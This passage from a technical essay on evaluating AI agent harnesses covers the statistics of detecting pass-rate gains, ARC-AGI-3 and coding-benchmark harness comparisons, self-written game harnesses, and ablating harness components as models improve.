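Only tasks on which the two versions get different results show which is better. Let *d* be the share of such tasks and *x* the gain in the pass rate that the team wants to detect. If the new version alone solves 12.5% of tasks and the old one alone solves 7.5%, then *d* = 0.20 and *x* = 0.05. The number of tasks needed is about:

```
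n = 7.84 d / x²
```

For this example, that is 627, or about 630 tasks.

The constant depends on two conventions. A 5% significance level means the test will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time when the change has no effect. A power of 80% means the test will detect a true gain of *x* 80% of the time.

Each task contributes a difference of +1, 0 or −1, with a variance of about *d*, so the average over *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*d*/*n*). At the 5% level, a gain is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of results to be significant, the true gain *x* must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. This gives *x* = 2.80√(*d*/*n*), or *n* = 7.84*d*/*x*².

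| Share of tasks that differ | Tasks to detect 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 78 | 314 | 1,960 |
| 0.20 | 157 | 627 | 3,920 |
| 0.30 | 235 | 941 | 5,880 |

A team can estimate *d* from a small pilot. *d* will rarely be much lower than the share of tasks whose result changes between two runs of the same version. If *d* is 13%, the figure Liu and Han measured, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes about 410 tasks.

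The formula slightly underestimates the smallest detectable gain. For 447 tasks and *d* = 0.14, it gives 5.0 points, while Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2. The formula fails when there are few tasks. At the same *d*, two runs of 45 tasks differ on only about six. If neither version is better, the chance that all the differing tasks favour the same version is 3% when six tasks differ and 6% when five do, so a result with only five differing tasks can never be significant at the 5% level. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks and this *d*, no gain, however large, reaches 80% power.

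Repeating the same few tasks doesn't solve this. Suppose a change turns certain failure into certain success on 7.5% of tasks and does the reverse on 2.5%. On another 20%, each version succeeds half the time. The two versions' results will differ on the first 10% of tasks and on about half of the other 20%, so *d* is again 0.20 and *x* is 0.05. Running each version once on 630 tasks gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Running each version 21 times on 30 tasks takes the same number of runs but gives a standard error of 5.8 points.

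The repeats average out the luck on each task, but they can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. About 10% of random 30-task sets contain no task that the change helps, and repeating runs on such a set would never reveal the benefit. Liu and Han cite evidence that such differences between tasks are large. In one analysis, differences between agents explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while differences in how each agent did on particular tasks explained 7% to 23%.

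Repeats do help when a team cares only about a fixed set of jobs, such as 30 reports that run every night. They also reduce the number of tasks needed, though not the number of runs. In the example above, running each version three times per task would cut the tasks needed to about 410 but roughly double the total runs. The analysis should first average each version's three runs on a task, because treating them as three separate tasks would make the result look more certain than it is.

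### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A harness can change a score by much more than five points. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and its scores depend partly on how efficiently the agent acts compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% in the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter.

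The standard harness gives every provider's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses the context management OpenAI designed for Astra, which keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the conversation raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

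Astra's two best scores come from different effort settings. Comparing the harnesses at the same setting gives a cleaner result:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

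The adapter adds no checker, so these gains come from memory alone. Someone comparing two checkers therefore has to keep context management the same, because changes to it could affect the results much more than the choice of checker does.

News reports made a worse comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made this mistake. With both models in the standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because the standard one compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its provider built for it.

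### One model in several coding harnesses

On coding tasks, established harnesses usually differ much less in how many tasks they solve, but their costs sometimes differ greatly. A third study, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), compared Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro.

| Comparison | Tasks | Gap between best and worst harness | Largest difference in cost |
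|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, four models | 391 to 445 | 2 to 9 points | 4 times, on the 45 hard tasks |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, three models | 642 | 1 to 8 points | 2 times the tokens, for Kimi K3 |
| Vats and Golev, two models | 50 | 2 and 8 points | About 40 times the tokens |

Vats and Golev's sample was too small to distinguish most of the pass rates, but the 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task was far too large to be due to chance. Vats and Golev acknowledge that some of this difference may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Establishing a large difference in token use takes far fewer tasks than establishing a small difference in pass rate.

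Liu and Han found that no harness was best across models, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. It didn't continue responses that reached the output limit, which ended 34 of its runs, and 33 of those failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

A harness's token use also depends on the model. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used more tokens overall and took 141 steps per task, while Claude Code took 104.

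Other comparisons show much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 34% in another. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three harnesses and five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points between harnesses.

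Some large score gaps may come from a poor fit between the harness and the benchmark. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A badly matched harness can keep a model from using most of its ability, so a comparison with one is little help in predicting what a team would gain by changing a harness that already works.

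### A harness that the model writes

A model can also write part of its own harness. In a chess competition, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the model write code to prevent illegal moves in 145 text-based games. They excluded games played through free-form conversation and removed any lists of legal moves from the rest.

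The model writes one function that proposes moves and another that judges whether a move is legal. The program then improves them in a loop:

1. It plays the game in ten parallel copies, for up to 1,000 steps, stopping when the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. It gives the model up to five failures, with their error messages, and asks for a new version of the code.
3. It keeps the versions in a tree and chooses which to improve next, balancing those with the most legal moves against less-tested alternatives.
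4. It stops when every move is legal or time runs out.

This took 14.5 rounds on average. In new test games, every move the finished code allowed was legal. During play, the model outputs a move and the code checks it. If the move is illegal, the harness prompts the model again with a warning.

Flash with its harness then played Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, in 16 two-player games, with 40 matches of each. Flash won 56.3% of the matches and Pro won 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, Flash averaged a reward of 0.745 with the harness and 0.673 without it, and Pro averaged 0.707.

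Only the comparison with plain Flash uses the same model on both sides. In the two-player games, Flash with the harness won 64.8% of its matches against plain Flash. Pro played without a harness, so the results don't show whether it would also have improved with one and beaten Flash again.

In a further experiment, the model wrote code that chose every move, so playing needed no language model. The code scored 0.870 on the one-player games, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high effort. The gap is small, and GPT-5.2 played each game only five times. Testing the two GPT-5.2 versions cost about $640, while running the code cost almost nothing. A full comparison would also include the cost of writing the code, which took 89.4 rounds on average.

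Each game needed its own harness, and the game could always check whether a move was legal. A software project rarely has a check that exact, but the method could suit a job with a strict validator, such as producing files that another program must accept.

### Removing parts one at a time

A harness also needs testing when a new model arrives, because each part rests on an assumption about what the model can't do by itself. Anthropic did this with Rajasekaran's harness, which had a planner, a generator and an evaluator. He first cut it back radically and tried some new ideas at the same time. The result was worse, and he couldn't tell which of the removed parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, giving him another reason to simplify.

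| Part | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprints | The generator built one feature at a time | Removed, and the generator stayed coherent without them |
| Planner | Expanded the request into a specification | Kept, because the generator planned fewer features without it |
| Evaluator | Graded every sprint | Moved to the end of the build, and worthwhile only on work near the model's limit |

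With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to the limit of what the generator could build alone, and the evaluator found important faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, the generator could do more alone, so the evaluator only added cost on easier tasks, but it still found missing features in harder parts.

Anthropic published no scores for these steps. The model also changed along with the harness, so the account doesn't establish whether Opus 4.5 could have worked without sprints by then. Running both models with and without sprints on the same tasks would answer that.

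Removing a part also requires a different statistical test, one that can show the loss is small enough to accept. A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show this. Liu and Han instead check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within a chosen margin, such as five points either way.

Testing parts separately can miss how they work together. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) studied a small model whose harness kept a ledger and a file of lessons from earlier runs. The ledger alone didn't measurably improve on the bare model, but the two together raised the score by 0.076 on the development tasks and 0.092 on held-out ones. Someone who tested only the ledger would have discarded it. If two checks catch the same fault, removing either one does no harm, but removing both lets the fault through. Each removal should therefore be tested on the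 harness left by the previous one.

Held-out tasks matter here too. For an even smaller model in the same study, removing the exit gate did not lower the score on the development tasks but lowered it by 0.077 on the held-out ones.

The effect of a harness part also varies between models. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), removing the controller that managed each run lowered Gemini-3.6-Flash's score by 13.4 points and Qwen-Flash's by 4.8, though the confidence interval for Qwen-Flash included zero.

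Many additions fail such tests. Parashar and colleagues list checks that they tried for coding and dropped. Adding a self-check of each requirement improved results on two tasks but worsened others, at 1.9 times the cost. Having the worker write its own tests before making a fix only matched the results of plain Claude Code, at 1.3 times the cost.

### Whether better models need less of a harness

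One view is that harnesses make up for weaknesses that better models won't have. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5.

More elaborate harnesses have also lost some of their advantage as models have improved. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports from leaderboard data that the harness OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied individual parts of one harness. A planning tool raised the success rate of weaker models, but for stronger ones it mainly cut costs by removing redundant checks after edits. Models that were good with the command line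 worked well without special tools for files and searches, and cost less to run that way.

Training a model with a harness can even make the harness harmful. The model in *Training with Harnesses* (2026) learned to reproduce a harness's procedure and then did as well or better without the harness. On a legal benchmark, the harness interfered with the trained model's reasoning when it was put back, because it supplied similar cases that pointed to obvious but wrong charges.

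The opposing view is that harnesses remain useful, but for harder tasks. Hu and colleagues found that on more open-ended tasks, such as generating a whole program, only sufficiently capable models could make good use of a complex harness. Their modular harness raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on such tasks by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that better context management helped a very strong model.

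Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether training could replace a harness. They trained models on records of a harness at work, but models of the same class still did significantly worse than the harness. However, a larger model or an easier task could close the gap, so a particular harness may not always be needed.

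According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weakness, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. Parts that separate roles or manage context depend less clearly on the model's strength, and a task longer than the context window will always need some harness. Checks that bring in outside information, such as a user's test account or a measurement from a live service, will also still be needed, because a better model can't deduce that information from the code.

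The earlier formula for repairs and breakages shows how both views can be right. A critic that helps a weaker worker model can make a stronger one less accurate on the same tasks. But if the team gives the stronger model harder tasks, and it fails on them as often as the weaker model failed on the original ones, the critic helps again, provided it can still find faults as often.
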